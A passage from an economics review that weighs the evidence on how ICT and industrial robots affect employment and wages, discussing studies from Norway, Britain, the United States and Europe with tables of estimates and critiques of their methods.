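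When an industry's ICT intensity rose by one percentage point more than average, the share of pay going to workers with a middle level of education fell by about 0.8 points relative to other industries, and the graduates' share rose by about 0.5. The least educated workers' share showed no significant change, as the routine-task account predicts, because many of them do non-routine manual jobs such as cleaning and driving. The pattern also appears in continental Europe, where wage inequality rose less than in the United States.

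The researchers describe these results as correlations, because they have no natural experiment. When they compare only the same industry across countries, the links are no longer statistically significant. The same industries, such as banking and telecommunications, computerised fastest nearly everywhere, so something else about them could have changed both their technology and their workforce. By simple estimates, ICT accounts for 8.5–13% of the growth in graduates' share of pay. The figure is 22–28% if the researchers instead predict each industry's ICT growth from how much ICT the same industry had in America in 1980. They think the simple estimates may be too low because ICT is hard to measure accurately.

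Autor and Dorn compare local labour markets within the United States. According to Michaels and colleagues, they find that low-skilled service jobs grew faster in places that started with more routine jobs. Autor and Dorn also find that computer use at work grew faster in these places. These findings are consistent with computers replacing routine workers, some of whom then take jobs in restaurants, cleaning and care. Similarly, young Germans in regions with many robots moved into services, though their new jobs were not especially low-skilled.

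### Broadband in Norway

The best evidence that one kind of ICT caused changes in pay comes from Norway, where the government set out to bring broadband to the whole country but couldn't fund it all at once. Broadband therefore reached municipalities in different years, depending largely on mountains, fjords and existing roads and tunnels. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) uses these differences in timing to study pay, employment and firms' output between 2001 and 2007.

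The table shows the estimated effect of going from no broadband in a municipality to broadband for every household, with standard errors in brackets:

| Group | Hourly wage (%) | Employment rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | +1.8 (0.7) | +2.1 (0.9) |
| Everyone without a degree | −0.6 (0.5) | +0.1 (0.3) |

Broadband raised pay and employment for graduates. In a finer breakdown, it lowered the wages of people who had not finished secondary school by about 1.1%, but their employment did not change significantly. So broadband seems to have made some workers' labour less valuable without putting many of them out of work. Like the studies of robots in commuting zones, this one compares places, so it can't detect effects that broadband had on the whole country.

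Differences in the tasks people do seem to explain part of the gap. A rise of ten percentage points in availability increased wages in jobs with a lot of abstract work (at the 75th percentile) by 0.9% relative to jobs with little (at the 25th). It reduced wages in highly routine jobs by 0.2% relative to less routine ones. The effect did not vary measurably with how much non-routine manual work a job involved. These results hardly change when the researchers compare people with the same level of education.

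Several checks support the idea that broadband caused these changes. Before broadband arrived, wages and employment had not grown faster in the municipalities that got it earlier, although these municipalities were more urban in the first years of the programme. The results stay much the same without Oslo and the other big cities, or without telecommunications and IT consultancy firms.

Estimates of broadband's effects may not predict its long-run effects, however. Firms with many graduates adopted broadband first, so the estimates for firms mostly describe businesses that were well placed to benefit. Firms also kept most of the gains at first. Akerman and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of the increase in graduates' productivity went into their wages.

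### Information technology and communication technology

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* that the two technologies have opposite effects on who makes decisions. Information technology makes it easier for people to find things out themselves, so a nurse with good medical software can diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor. Communication technology makes it easier to ask somebody else. Ambassadors once made decisions about war and peace because instructions took so long to arrive, but now they mostly follow orders from home.

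Their model treats this as a choice between learning and asking. Suppose a problem comes up ten times a year in a factory. Training a worker to solve it costs $200 a year, and asking a manager costs $15 each time, or $150 a year, so the worker asks. If new software cuts the training cost to $100, it becomes cheaper for the worker to learn. If a new network then cuts the cost of asking to $5, or $50 a year, the decision goes back to the manager. (The figures are invented.)

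Data on American and European manufacturers largely fit this. Plant managers have more freedom over investment and hiring in firms with software that gathers company data in one system. Production workers have more control over their own work where they use computer-assisted design and manufacturing, and each plant manager can supervise more people. Both workers and plant managers have less freedom in firms with internal networks.

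Bloom and colleagues use two instrumental variables to check whether the technology is the cause, and both strengthen the results. The first is a firm's distance from the German town where the leading supplier of the company-wide software started, because firms nearby were more likely to adopt it. The second is the cost of telecommunications, which differs between countries because of regulation.

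The study measures who makes decisions rather than how many people have jobs, but it shows that equal amounts of ICT investment can change jobs in opposite ways. Workers can also lose jobs without automation when communication technology allows their work to move to people elsewhere. The Boston Fed article points out that once cheques were turned into images, the people keying in the amounts no longer had to be near the paper. One American bank sent images from around the country to Atlanta for keying, and the economists expected competition to push much of this work to low-wage countries.

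### Disputes about timing and low-wage jobs

Polarisation arrived late, which is a difficulty for the routine-task account. Computers spread through American workplaces from the 1970s onwards, and if they were already replacing clerks, the middle should have been losing ground to the bottom. Instead, the lowest-paid American workers fell further behind the middle during the 1980s, and the gap stopped widening only around 1990. In the eleven countries that Michaels and colleagues studied, the middle group's average share of pay rose over 1980 to 2004 as a whole and fell only in the last six years.

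Michaels and colleagues suggest that less educated workers were the first to lose routine jobs. Many of them did repetitive factory work, which declined substantially in the 1970s, so later computerisation mainly affected office workers with a middle level of education. This is plausible, but it makes the theory less precise, because who loses out then depends on who holds the remaining routine jobs.

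They also point out that many more people were finishing secondary school. A group's share of pay can rise because it has more members, even while employers want fewer of them relative to other workers. This could explain why the middle group's share fell late, but it also makes national trends a poor test of the theory, which is compatible with either a rising or a falling share. Comparing industries is more informative, and the middle group did lose ground in the industries where ICT grew fastest.

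The growth of low-wage jobs, such as those of waiters and carers, is harder to explain. Computers may have reduced the number of middle-wage jobs, but that alone doesn't create low-wage ones. The model yields no prediction about non-routine manual work, which declined in every decade from 1960 to 1998 in the American data. Michaels and colleagues also find no significant link between ICT and the least educated workers' share of pay.

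Defenders of the account reply that the link is indirect, because well-paid people buy more meals out, cleaning and childcare. Spiezia (2018), in *ICT Investments and Labour Demand in OECD Countries*, cites research by Mazzolari and Ragusa showing that employment in jobs that replace housework grew faster in American cities where the highest earners' share of pay rose more. The extra spending by high earners may explain about a third of the growth in such jobs among workers without degrees in the 1990s.

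That supports the second step of the argument, that high incomes create service jobs, but not the first, that computers raise those incomes. Top earners would spend in much the same way if their incomes had risen because of finance, trade or lower taxes. The evidence that ICT reduces demand for middle-skilled workers relative to graduates is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it creates low-wage jobs.

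## Why estimates of ICT's effect on total employment disagree

Studies of whole countries reach opposite conclusions about whether ICT reduces employment. *The effect of ICT adoption on labour demand* (Goaied and Sassi, 2019) covers rich and poor countries in five regions from 1990 to 2015 and finds that ICT reduces labour demand everywhere, both at first and in the long run. *Is ICT a Complement or Substitute?* (Nipo, Bujang and colleagues) covers 2006 to 2018 and finds that ICT lowers unemployment in every group of countries except the Middle East.

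The two studies measure different outcomes over different periods, though the periods overlap by a decade. Both use the generalised method of moments, which in studies like these usually means predicting a country's current use of ICT from its use in earlier years. This works only if earlier use has no other connection with employment today, which is hard to believe because countries that adopted the internet early also tended to have better schools, more stable governments and different industries. Neither result is strong evidence, and the causes of the disagreement are easier to see in studies of places, industries and firms.

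### Everyone uses computers

Many industries had no robots in the 1990s, so researchers could compare them with industries that had them, but every industry has used computers, so researchers can only compare heavy users with lighter ones. If computers eliminated 5% of jobs in industries that use them heavily and 4% in the rest, this comparison would show a loss of only 1%. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) raises this possibility for American manufacturing, where information technology may have spread so widely that it is also transforming industries that invest little in it.

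In *Untangling Trade and Technology*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015) compare the same 722 commuting zones as the American robot study. They measure the share of each zone's workers in routine occupations, such as clerks and machine operators, at the start of each decade, rather than how many computers it had. Zones with a larger share had more work that computers could take over. To avoid picking up recent changes in the local economy, they predict this share from the zone's industries in 1950. They estimate its effect on employment between 1990 and 2007 alongside that of Chinese imports, which mostly affected other zones.

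They conclude that imports sharply reduced employment while computerisation had a "largely neutral" overall effect. The table converts their estimates into the difference between a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th, in percentage points of the employment-to-population ratio per decade:

| Exposure | Best estimate | Range within two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs, estimated alone | −0.2 | −1.8 to +1.4 |
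| Routine jobs, allowing for imports | −0.8 | −2.6 to +1.1 |
| Chinese imports, allowing for routine jobs | −0.9 | −1.4 to −0.4 |

When the same calculation includes computerisation and imports, the best estimates of their effects are almost equal, but the import estimate is far more precise. The computerisation estimate is compatible with a gain in employment or with a loss larger than the one from imports, so "neutral" is too strong a word. A simpler estimate that does not use the 1950 data is more precise and suggests a loss of about 0.6 points, which is borderline statistically significant.

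The share of routine jobs is also an imperfect measure of exposure to ICT. It includes assembly workers, whom robots can replace, so the estimate may partly reflect the effect of robots.

### Different goods under one name

Estimates also depend on which kind of ICT a study measures. Ciarli, Jaccoud and Petit (2022), in *Heterogeneous Adjustments of Employment to Automation Technologies*, separate three kinds in manufacturing across 144 regions of seven European countries from 1996 to 2017. They follow employment in each region's industries for up to fifteen years after an increase in each technology. These are the changes associated with a 10% increase:

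| Technology | Employment in the same year | Largest effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication technology | +0.5% | About +1%, after 8–9 years | Fades |
| Software and databases | +0.3% | About +1%, after 8–9 years | Fades |
| Information technology | −0.3% | −1.6%, after 7 years | Reverses |

By these estimates, an industry that increased all three by 10% would employ 0.5% more people in the same year, while one that increased only information technology by that much would employ 0.3% fewer. A study that added the three together could find a positive or negative effect on employment, depending on which ones firms bought.

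The exact figures are less reliable than the general point. Firms tend to buy computers, networks and software together, so estimates of their separate effects can easily take opposite signs by accident. Nobody records how much ICT each region's industries own, so Ciarli and colleagues divide up national totals using regional employment and investment. They use the same regional investment figures for every technology, which makes the technologies look even more alike.

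Acemoglu and colleagues face a similar problem with two measures of information technology use in American factories. One is the share of an industry's investment that goes to computers, and the other is its use of 17 advanced manufacturing technologies, including computer-aided design, factory networks and robots. Among the industries with data on both, the measures are uncorrelated, and they lead to different conclusions about which workers lose. Industries that spent more on computers cut pay to production workers by more than pay to other staff, but industries that used more of the 17 technologies did not.

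Some kinds of ICT replace others. DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues (2024) study a British tax incentive for capital investment, which made it cheaper to own computers but not to rent computing from a cloud provider. Firms bought more IT equipment but were slower to adopt cloud computing, big-data analysis and AI. They also reduced their demand for workers who analyse data, but not for other workers. A study of IT capital would show these firms becoming more digital and needing fewer analysts, although they were adopting some digital technologies more slowly. This is one of the few recent causal estimates, and it concerns the choice between two kinds of computing rather than the effect of having more of both.

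### Cheaper production, new products and falling sales

A firm can use ICT to make its existing products with fewer people or to offer something new. Hötte and colleagues find that new products mostly create jobs, while the evidence on new production methods is mixed. ICT investment figures do not separate the two uses. A retailer may spend the same amount on software that replaces its stock clerks as on an online shop that needs packers and drivers.

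If ICT makes production cheaper, industries that use a lot of it should lower their prices and sell more. Acemoglu and colleagues test this in 359 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. They exclude the industries that make computers and electronic components because they want to measure the effect on industries that use ICT. As a result, they don't count the jobs that other industries' ICT spending supports in computer and component factories.

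From the 1990s, sales in the industries that invested most in computers fell relative to the rest of manufacturing, and employment fell even faster. Their prices did not fall relative to those of other industries. Their output per worker rose by at most a few percentage points more than elsewhere, and this gap had disappeared by 2009. Price statistics may miss improvements in quality, so better products could explain why relative prices did not fall, but not why relative sales did.

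This study finds fewer jobs where there were more computers, but that is weak evidence that computers eliminated jobs. Something else may have reduced demand for these industries' products, which would lower both sales and employment. In the American industries that adopted robots, by contrast, value added grew faster while employment fell, as we would expect if robots displaced workers. When Acemoglu and colleagues look at changes in computer investment instead of its average level, they find that industries where it rose faster did not lose more jobs than the others, which also counts against blaming computers.

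The timing of the relative job losses is also hard to explain if computers caused them. The losses occurred mainly between the early 1990s and the early 2000s and then stopped, although computers kept getting better and cheaper.

### Gains and losses in different jobs

ICT can raise demand for one group of workers and reduce it for another, so a study's estimate depends on which workers it includes. The clearest evidence comes from Britain. Between April 2000 and March 2004, small firms, mostly those with up to 50 employees, could deduct the full cost of ICT from their taxable profits in the year they bought it. *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do* (Gaggl and Wright, 2017) compares firms just below the 50-employee limit with firms just above it, which should otherwise have been similar.

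Firms just below the limit spent about £71,000 a year more on software and £13,000 more on hardware. The table shows how their workers' pay and hours differed, with standard errors in brackets:

| Workers | Weekly earnings (£) | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | +23.0 (4.6) | +0.89 (0.26) |
| Managers, professionals and technicians | +42.4 (11.6) | +0.53 (0.22) |
| Clerical and sales staff | −8.6 (4.8) | −0.53 (0.31) |
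| Service workers | +4.5 (4.3) | +0.25 (0.35) |
| Production and craft workers | −6.4 (4.7) | −0.11 (0.54) |

The average worker at these firms earned about 7% more. People in non-routine cognitive jobs gained, clerical and sales staff probably lost a little, and manual workers saw no clear change. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether ICT helps workers if some studied managers and others studied clerks.

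Several checks suggest that the tax break caused these differences. Firms did not cluster just below the limit to qualify, and they did not spend more on other equipment. Gaggl and Wright also find no such differences in pay or hours before the tax break, or in the public sector, which could not claim it.

But the study can't show whether ICT created jobs. Gaggl and Wright describe the longer hours as additional employment, but they measure average hours per worker. They also compare firms with nearly the same number of employees, so the comparison would miss any hiring or dismissals. Average hours rose more overall than in any single group, which suggests that part of the increase came from a shift towards managers and professionals, who work longer weeks than clerks.

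Studies that do count workers at firms often report job gains. Kılıçaslan and Töngür (2018), for example, find that ICT capital creates jobs at Turkish manufacturers. As with robots, though, some of a firm's new jobs may come at the expense of jobs at competitors that the study's data leave out.

Comparing occupations creates a similar difficulty. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) uses American surveys that asked people whether they used a computer at work. It finds that employment grew faster in occupations and industries where more people did, even among highly routine and middle-wage occupations. According to an article republished by MTLC, a Massachusetts technology association, occupations with above-average computer use grew about 0.9% a year faster than others between 1980 and 2013.

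ITIF's *Why computers don't replace workers* (2016) cites this research as evidence against the idea that computers eliminate jobs. But the people who lose work to a computer may not be the ones who use it. If managers start typing their own letters on computers, typists lose their jobs. Bessen finds that occupations with many computers take work from other occupations, though he still concludes that computers caused no significant net job loss. The faster growth of computer-using occupations can't show this by itself, because some of that growth was work taken from other occupations. Growing occupations may also have been the ones where employers could afford computers.

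Autor, Dorn and Hanson find that both women and men lost routine jobs in the American commuting zones that had many of them, but only men made up for the losses in managerial, professional and technical work. Women's employment ratio fell by about 1.8 percentage points a decade more in a highly exposed zone than in a less exposed one, while the estimate for men is slightly positive and very imprecise. Most of the women no longer employed had left the labour force, so they would not appear in unemployment figures.

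Estimates also depend on which industries a study covers. The OECD estimates that ICT investment reduced labour demand mostly in manufacturing, but also in business services, trade, transport and finance, and that it raised demand somewhat in construction, culture, government and care. Much of the research uses manufacturing data because they are the most detailed, so it may miss jobs created in other sectors.

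### Reorganisation and delay

A new computer system may have little effect until a firm changes how it works, as Cabot Bank did when it had each clerk handle all the problems on an account. Economists often use this delay to explain why ICT's effects are hard to find, since a study that ends too early would miss them.

The British evidence confirms that firms reorganise, but it doesn't show that they take long to do so. Between 2002 and 2004, firms that qualified for the tax break were more likely than slightly larger firms to introduce advanced management techniques and change their organisational structure. Pay and hours responded in the first years of the policy, but the difference between the two groups had vanished by 2005, even though software and computers bought in 2003 would still have been in use. Gaggl and Wright call this "something of a mystery", but suggest that larger firms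 may have caught up or that some small firms may have abandoned their new methods.

Job losses may come later than job gains. A firm needs people who can run a new system as soon as it arrives, but it can put off dismissing clerks whose work has shrunk. Gaggl and Wright cite Jaimovich and Siu's finding that about 92% of the routine jobs lost in the United States since the 1980s disappeared within a year after a recession. If firms wait for a downturn to cut these jobs, a study of a few good years would find gains for managers and only small losses for clerks, much as the British study did.

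The delay before ICT affects employment also differs between industries. Ciarli and colleagues find that employment responded in the same year in European industries that already used a lot of technology, such as vehicles and electronics, but only after the fourth year in other industries. A three-year study of food or textile factories would therefore probably find no effect on employment.

The kind of work affected also changes over longer periods. American areas with many routine jobs lost factory production work fastest in the 1980s, more slowly in the 1990s, and not measurably after 2000. Outside manufacturing, the effect on routine jobs more than doubled between the 1980s and the 1990s and grew by about another half in the 2000s. Autor, Dorn and Hanson interpret this as a shift from automating production to computerising office work. A study of factories after 2000 would therefore find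 no displacement, even though displacement in offices was becoming most severe at that time.

The OECD estimates that the effect of ICT investment on total labour demand disappears in the very long run. Spiezia adds that economic theory predicts a positive overall effect in the long run under certain conditions, but that institutions and policies are likely to determine the effect before then.

### Three meanings of "ambiguous"

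If a study finds that ICT changed employment by 0%, there are three possible explanations. Managers may have gained as many jobs as clerks lost, ICT may have affected hardly anyone's job, or the true effect may have been anywhere between −5% and +5%, with data too poor to narrow it down. Economists might call all three results ambiguous, but workers would have little to worry about only in the second case.

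ICT has mixed effects across the kinds of work people do. In both the British and the American data, routine office workers lost ground. British managers and professionals clearly gained, while the corresponding gains in American commuting zones are less certain. The effect on each group is fairly predictable. Whether the effect is positive or negative becomes unclear only when researchers add the groups together.

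**Effects near zero.** An estimate shows that an effect is small only if it is both close to zero and precise. The estimate for service workers at the British firms comes reasonably close to meeting this standard, since their working week probably changed by no more than an hour in either direction. The Norwegian broadband study also puts the effect on the employment rate of people without degrees between about −0.5 and +0.7 percentage points. Each result covers only a few years and one kind of change, so neither rules out larger effects of ICT as a whole.

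The best description of the evidence on total employment is that the data cannot identify ICT's effect. The American local estimates allow for anything from a large loss to a moderate gain, the British study holds firm size roughly constant, and the country studies contradict one another. Newer research has not settled the question. Bosone and colleagues find that employment grew faster in European industries that invested more in ICT, but this is a correlation, and industries may invest in ICT because they are growing. Hötte and colleagues find no evidence in earlier research that ICT destroys more jobs than it creates, but the studies they review had no comparison with an economy without computers, and a review cannot supply one.

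## Studies that measure robots and ICT side by side

Economists have mostly studied robots and computers separately, in different countries and periods and with different methods, so some of the contrast between the two technologies may come from how economists studied them. To compare them more fairly, economists can either sort existing studies by common rules or measure both technologies in the same places over the same years.

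### What a count of studies shows

Hötte and colleagues searched for articles published between 1988 and April 2021, found 8,748, and kept the 127 that measured how technology has affected employment in developed countries since the 1980s. Of these, 45 cover ICT and 17 cover robots. In the 2023 journal version of their review, they call the effects of robots on labour demand "relatively clear-cut" and describe those of ICT as more ambiguous. They present the claim about robots as economists' main view, so it is partly a report of opinion, but their counts show how far the evidence supports it.

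For each study, the reviewers recorded whether it found that technology replaced workers, created jobs, or raised productivity or incomes. "Depends" means the result varied between groups of workers, industries or types of technology. "Weak" means the effect was negligible or had low statistical significance.

| Effect | Technology | Studies | Found it | Depends | Weak | Did not find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
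| Replaces workers | Robots | 15 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Replaces workers | ICT | 37 | 23 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Creates jobs | Robots | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Creates jobs | ICT | 30 | 23 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Raises productivity or incomes | Robots | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Raises productivity or incomes | ICT | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Studies of robots do agree more about displacement. 87% of them found it, compared with 62% of the ICT studies, and nine ICT studies found none. But robot studies also agree that robots create jobs, so agreement about displacement can't settle what happens to employment overall. The reviewers counted the results on net employment separately:

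| Technology | Studies | Positive | Depends | Weak | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 14 | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) | 4 (29%) | 3 (21%) |
| ICT | 26 | 7 (27%) | 11 (42%) | 6 (23%) | 2 (8%) |

The robot results here are unclear. Studies finding that robots raised employment outnumber those finding that they lowered it by only two. Hötte and colleagues themselves conclude that new jobs tend to offset those lost to robots. Their contrast between robots and ICT is therefore right about displacement but wrong if "labour demand" means the total number of jobs.

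The ICT results are ambiguous in a different way. The most common finding is that the effect varies, usually by type of worker, which fits the evidence that managers gained while clerks lost. Just over half of the studies of each technology report results by skill (24 of 45 for ICT and 9 of 17 for robots), so this finding is not simply due to ICT researchers looking at different groups more often.

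The review is less informative about where the new jobs near robots come from. Hötte and colleagues think most are in making and maintaining the machines, because the robot studies don't cover robots helping people with their tasks. This is a guess, since robots could still help workers in ways nobody looked for. Of the nine studies that found new jobs, three also found a net gain in employment, and the other six had ambiguous net results. One of the three, by Gentili and colleagues, found the largest gains in the industries with the most robots, but these were high-tech and employ a small share of all workers.

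### Why counting studies can mislead

A count ignores the size and precision of each estimate. Suppose the true effect is a 2% loss of jobs, and ten studies each estimate it with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Probably only two or three of them would find a statistically significant loss, so a count would show seven or eight studies without one, although the ten estimates together would be strong evidence of a loss. Hötte and colleagues could not combine the sizes of the effects because the studies they reviewed measure technology and employment in too many different ways.

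The number of studies is also small. If all the results on displacement were independent, a gap at least as large as the one between 13 of 15 and 23 of 37 would arise by chance about one time in ten. But most of the robot studies use the same IFR data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The rules for what counts as displacement are loose. A study can qualify if it finds that technology reduced employment, reduced labour's share of income, or raised demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. Hötte and colleagues acknowledge that relative demand can shift without a machine replacing anyone, for example when a technology creates a new industry that employs mostly skilled people. The study of 37 countries by de Vries and colleagues counts as evidence that robots replace workers. It is good evidence of a shift away from routine manual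 jobs, but it found no significant change in total employment. The thirteen also include a survey that asked people whether they had lost work to robots and a simulation of the German economy from 1980 to 2000, each given the same weight as the comparison of 722 American commuting zones.

Gaggl and Wright's study of the British tax break is counted among the nine ICT studies without displacement, but it compared firms of nearly the same size, so it could hardly have detected dismissals. It also found that clerical and sales staff probably lost some hours and pay. The cross-country study by Goaied and Sassi is one of the two ICT studies counted as showing a negative net effect, though its method can't easily separate the effect of ICT from other differences between countries. Reclassifying either study would change the ICT percentages only slightly.

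Journals also publish significant results more readily than insignificant ones. Hötte and colleagues argue that this bias should influence the counts for all the effects about equally, because similar shares of studies found each one. Of all the studies that examined each effect, 67% found displacement, 81% found job creation, and 70% found gains in productivity and incomes. But nobody knows what these shares would have been without the bias, so their similarity doesn't show that the bias is similar. The reviewers got much the same picture when they counted only the 79 studies in higher-ranked journals. This tests whether journal quality affects the counts, but it can't reveal results that no journal published.

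In theory, lowering prices is one important way machines make up for the jobs they take, but only three of the 127 studies report what happened to prices. The review also predates work on Japanese robot prices and on workers' moves between jobs in 16 European countries, both of which are relatively favourable to robots.

### Measuring both at once in American commuting zones

If the same industries buy robots and computers, a study of only one technology can mistake the other's effects for its own. Suppose robots reduce an industry's employment by 3%, computers raise it by 2%, and every industry that buys one also buys the other. A study of either technology alone would find a loss of 1%, which understates the job losses from robots and makes computers appear to reduce employment. Including both technologies in one calculation solves the problem only if some industries buy mostly robots and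 others buy mostly computers.

American industries meet this condition reasonably well. Acemoglu and Restrepo find no strong positive correlation between an industry's adoption of robots and its investment in information technology. They therefore add a second measure to their comparison of commuting zones, exposure to IT capital, which they construct much like exposure to robots. The table shows the estimates when they include both, with standard errors in brackets:

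| Outcome and method | Robots | IT capital |
|---|---|---|
| Employment ratio, 1990–2007 (points) | −0.445 (0.058) | +0.006 (0.009) |
| Employment ratio, 1990s and 2000s as separate periods (points) | −0.507 (0.053) | +0.054 (0.032) |
| Hourly wages, 1990–2007 (%) | −0.854 (0.135) | +0.067 (0.017) |
| Hourly wages, 1990s and 2000s as separate periods (%) | −1.344 (0.202) | +0.123 (0.050) |

The sizes of the estimates in the two columns are not comparable, because the robot estimates are for one more robot per thousand workers and the IT estimates are for a given proportional rise in IT capital. Their signs and precision are still informative. Zones with more exposure to robots lost jobs and pay, while those with more exposure to IT capital did not lose jobs and had faster wage growth.

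The robot estimate for 1990 to 2007 is −0.448 without IT capital in the regression and −0.445 with it. This is strong evidence that computers arriving at the same time did not cause the job losses in places with many robots. It is probably the most useful result in the table, because it doesn't require a good estimate of IT's own effect.

Acemoglu and Restrepo take the IT estimates as support for their theory, in which only machines that take over tasks displace workers. Exposure to ordinary capital, such as buildings and presses, gives a similar pattern, with higher wages and no significant change in employment between 1990 and 2007. The effects of IT therefore seem closer to those of ordinary capital than to those of robots. But an estimate near zero could also mean that IT displaced many people and created as many jobs. The theory predicts a loss only from displacement, which this measure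 can't separate from job creation.

The IT estimates are also weaker evidence of causation. For robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo use adoption in Europe to filter out purely American influences on investment. For IT, they use the actual growth of each industry's capital. An industry whose sales are rising buys more computers and pays higher wages, and this alone could produce the positive estimates.

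The calculation also adjusts for each zone's share of routine jobs. If computers eliminated jobs mainly in places with many clerks and machine operators, that adjustment would remove part of the loss from the estimate for IT capital, making it too small. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who used that share to measure computerisation, estimated a modest loss, though very imprecisely. So the American evidence clearly distinguishes the effect of robots from that of IT investment, but it doesn't show that computers eliminated no jobs.

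### The same comparison in Europe

Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler found a similar contrast in their 2018 study for Bruegel, which compares regions in six EU countries. Each additional robot was associated with about 3.4 fewer jobs, while ICT had a positive effect on employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparable estimate for a local area in the United States is about six, so a robot seems to have eliminated roughly half as many jobs in a European region as in an American commuting zone. Their national estimate of 3.3 is close to the European figure only by coincidence.

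The result fits the idea that robots mostly replace workers and ICT mostly assists them. But it may not hold for other periods, since Antón and colleagues found mostly positive effects of robots after 2005. Like the American estimate, the positive estimate for ICT may also arise because regions with growing industries tend to invest more.

Jestl's 2024 study of EU regions, *Industrial robots, and information and communication technology*, separates manufacturing from other sectors and finds only weak effects on total regional employment. Robots were associated with fewer jobs in manufacturing, especially in car-making, but with more jobs in services, much as in Germany. The estimates for ICT vary by type of ICT. Robots therefore show the pattern that economists usually attribute to ICT, in which some workers lose, others gain, and the net effect on employment is small. But with robots it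 is easier to predict which workers will be in each group, because most robots are in factories.

*The impact of ICT and robots on labour market outcomes of demographic groups in Europe*, also from 2024, instead divides workers by age and sex. In it, Albinowski and Lewandowski study 14 countries from 2010 to 2018. They find that the two technologies raised the employment share of young and prime-aged women and reduced that of older women and prime-aged men. ICT particularly hurt older women in office and other cognitive jobs, while robots hurt young men in routine manual jobs. ICT accounted for much more of the overall change than robots did.

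These changes in shares always add up to zero, so they can't show whether either technology reduced total employment. They do show that a technology with an ambiguous effect can matter more than one with a clear effect. Robots may affect the workers they reach more predictably, but far more people work with computers.

### Twenty European countries from 1995 to 2020

The studies so far estimate separate effects for robots and ICT. In a March 2026 study for the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, Bosone and colleagues also test whether the effect of one technology depends on the other. Their data cover 301 country-sector pairs, such as food production in Poland, in 20 countries. They describe these as EU countries, but one is Norway, which is not in the EU. Germany is not included. Most of the sectors are in manufacturing, and the rest are farming, mining,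 utilities, construction, scientific research, and health and social care.

The study needs sectors with robot data, so it leaves out banks, shops, telecommunications firms and public offices, where computers could have replaced many clerks. Its ICT results therefore mainly show how ICT relates to employment in factories.

Bosone and colleagues compare each country-sector pair's employment growth between 1995 and 2020 with its increase in robots and its average ICT investment. They control for anything shared by all sectors in a country or by the same sector in every country. They also adjust for the sector's initial employment, because large sectors tended to grow more slowly. Employment fell by about 0.5% a year in the average pair, partly because manufacturing was shrinking.

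Employment grew faster in sectors that invested more in ICT. For each additional 1% of its fixed assets that a sector invested in ICT per year, its employment grew about 0.26 percentage points a year faster. An additional 1% is a large difference, since the typical sector invested only about 0.33% of its fixed assets in ICT each year.

Robots on their own have no statistically significant link with employment. The estimate is roughly 0.6 more jobs in the sector for each additional robot, with a two-standard-error range from about 0.1 fewer jobs to 1.4 more. This appears to conflict with the American finding that a robot eliminates about two local factory jobs, but the American estimate is designed to isolate adoption driven by improvements in robots, while this one includes sectors that bought robots because business was good.

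### How the effect of robots varies with ICT

The average hides a difference between sectors that already had robots in 1995 and those that had none. To find it, Bosone and colleagues estimate a separate robot effect for each group and let that effect rise or fall with ICT investment. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on the amount of another. For one more robot per 100 employees, their estimates imply that employment over the 25 years changes by about:

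- *0.97% + 1.12% × ICT investment*, in sectors without robots in 1995;
- *1.25% − 1.68% × ICT investment*, in sectors with robots in 1995.

ICT investment here is a yearly percentage of fixed assets. If a sector had robots in 1995 and invested 0.5% a year in ICT, each additional robot per 100 employees went with about 0.4% more employment (1.25 − 1.68 × 0.5). The table applies the two formulas to low, typical and high ICT investment:

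| ICT investment (% of fixed assets) | No robots in 1995 | Robots in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 (10th percentile) | +1.0% | +1.2% |
| 0.33 (median) | +1.3% | +0.7% |
| 1.14 (90th percentile) | +2.3% | −0.7% |
| 2.00 | +3.2% | −2.1% |

In sectors that had robots at the start, more robots were associated with more jobs where ICT investment was low and fewer jobs where it was high. The estimate changes sign when ICT investment reaches about 0.75% of fixed assets. In sectors that started without robots, the estimate is positive at every level of ICT investment and appears to grow with it, but neither part of the formula behind this estimate is statistically significant. Only the estimates in the right-hand column are reasonably well established.

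Bosone and colleagues report larger numbers because they describe larger changes. They calculate the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in robots, which, judging from their coefficients, is about 17 robots per 100 employees in sectors that already had them. That increase was associated with employment growing 0.8 percentage points a year faster at the 10th percentile of ICT investment and 0.4 points slower at the 90th. In sectors that started without robots, the gains were just under 0.2 points and 0.4 points, but those figures are for an increase of fewer than 5 robots per 100 employees, so they aren't directly comparable with the first pair.

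The decline of 0.4 points a year is not statistically different from zero. The estimate becomes significantly negative only when ICT investment exceeds 1.4% of fixed assets, which is above the 90th percentile of 1.14%. Only 15 of the 301 pairs, about 5% of the sample, invested that much. The interaction as a whole is significant, a little over two standard errors from zero. There is decent evidence that robots are associated with less job growth where ICT investment is higher, but much weaker evidence that they are associated with job losses.

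The same pattern appears when the comparison starts in 2000 and after adjusting for trade. Hours worked follow employment closely, which suggests that sectors changed how many people they employed rather than how long each person worked.

The link between ICT and more jobs is a little less secure. When Bosone and colleagues adjust for how much each sector traded in 1995, the ICT estimate falls from 0.065 to 0.047 and its standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.038, so the estimate is no longer significant. Part of the change may be due to the smaller sample, which has only 263 pairs because trade data are missing for the others. The estimate remains significant when they adjust for trade growth instead.

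### Why this is a correlation

Bosone and colleagues measure robots, ICT and employment over the same 25 years and use no instrumental variable, so they can't tell whether technology changed employment or something else changed all three. A Polish factory that wins orders from abroad may buy robots and computers and hire people in the same year. A French factory that is losing orders to Poland may buy them to cut costs while dismissing people. Technology would seem to create jobs at the Polish factory and destroy them at the French one. Adjusting for a sector's trade helps but doesn't account for every reason a sector might grow or shrink.

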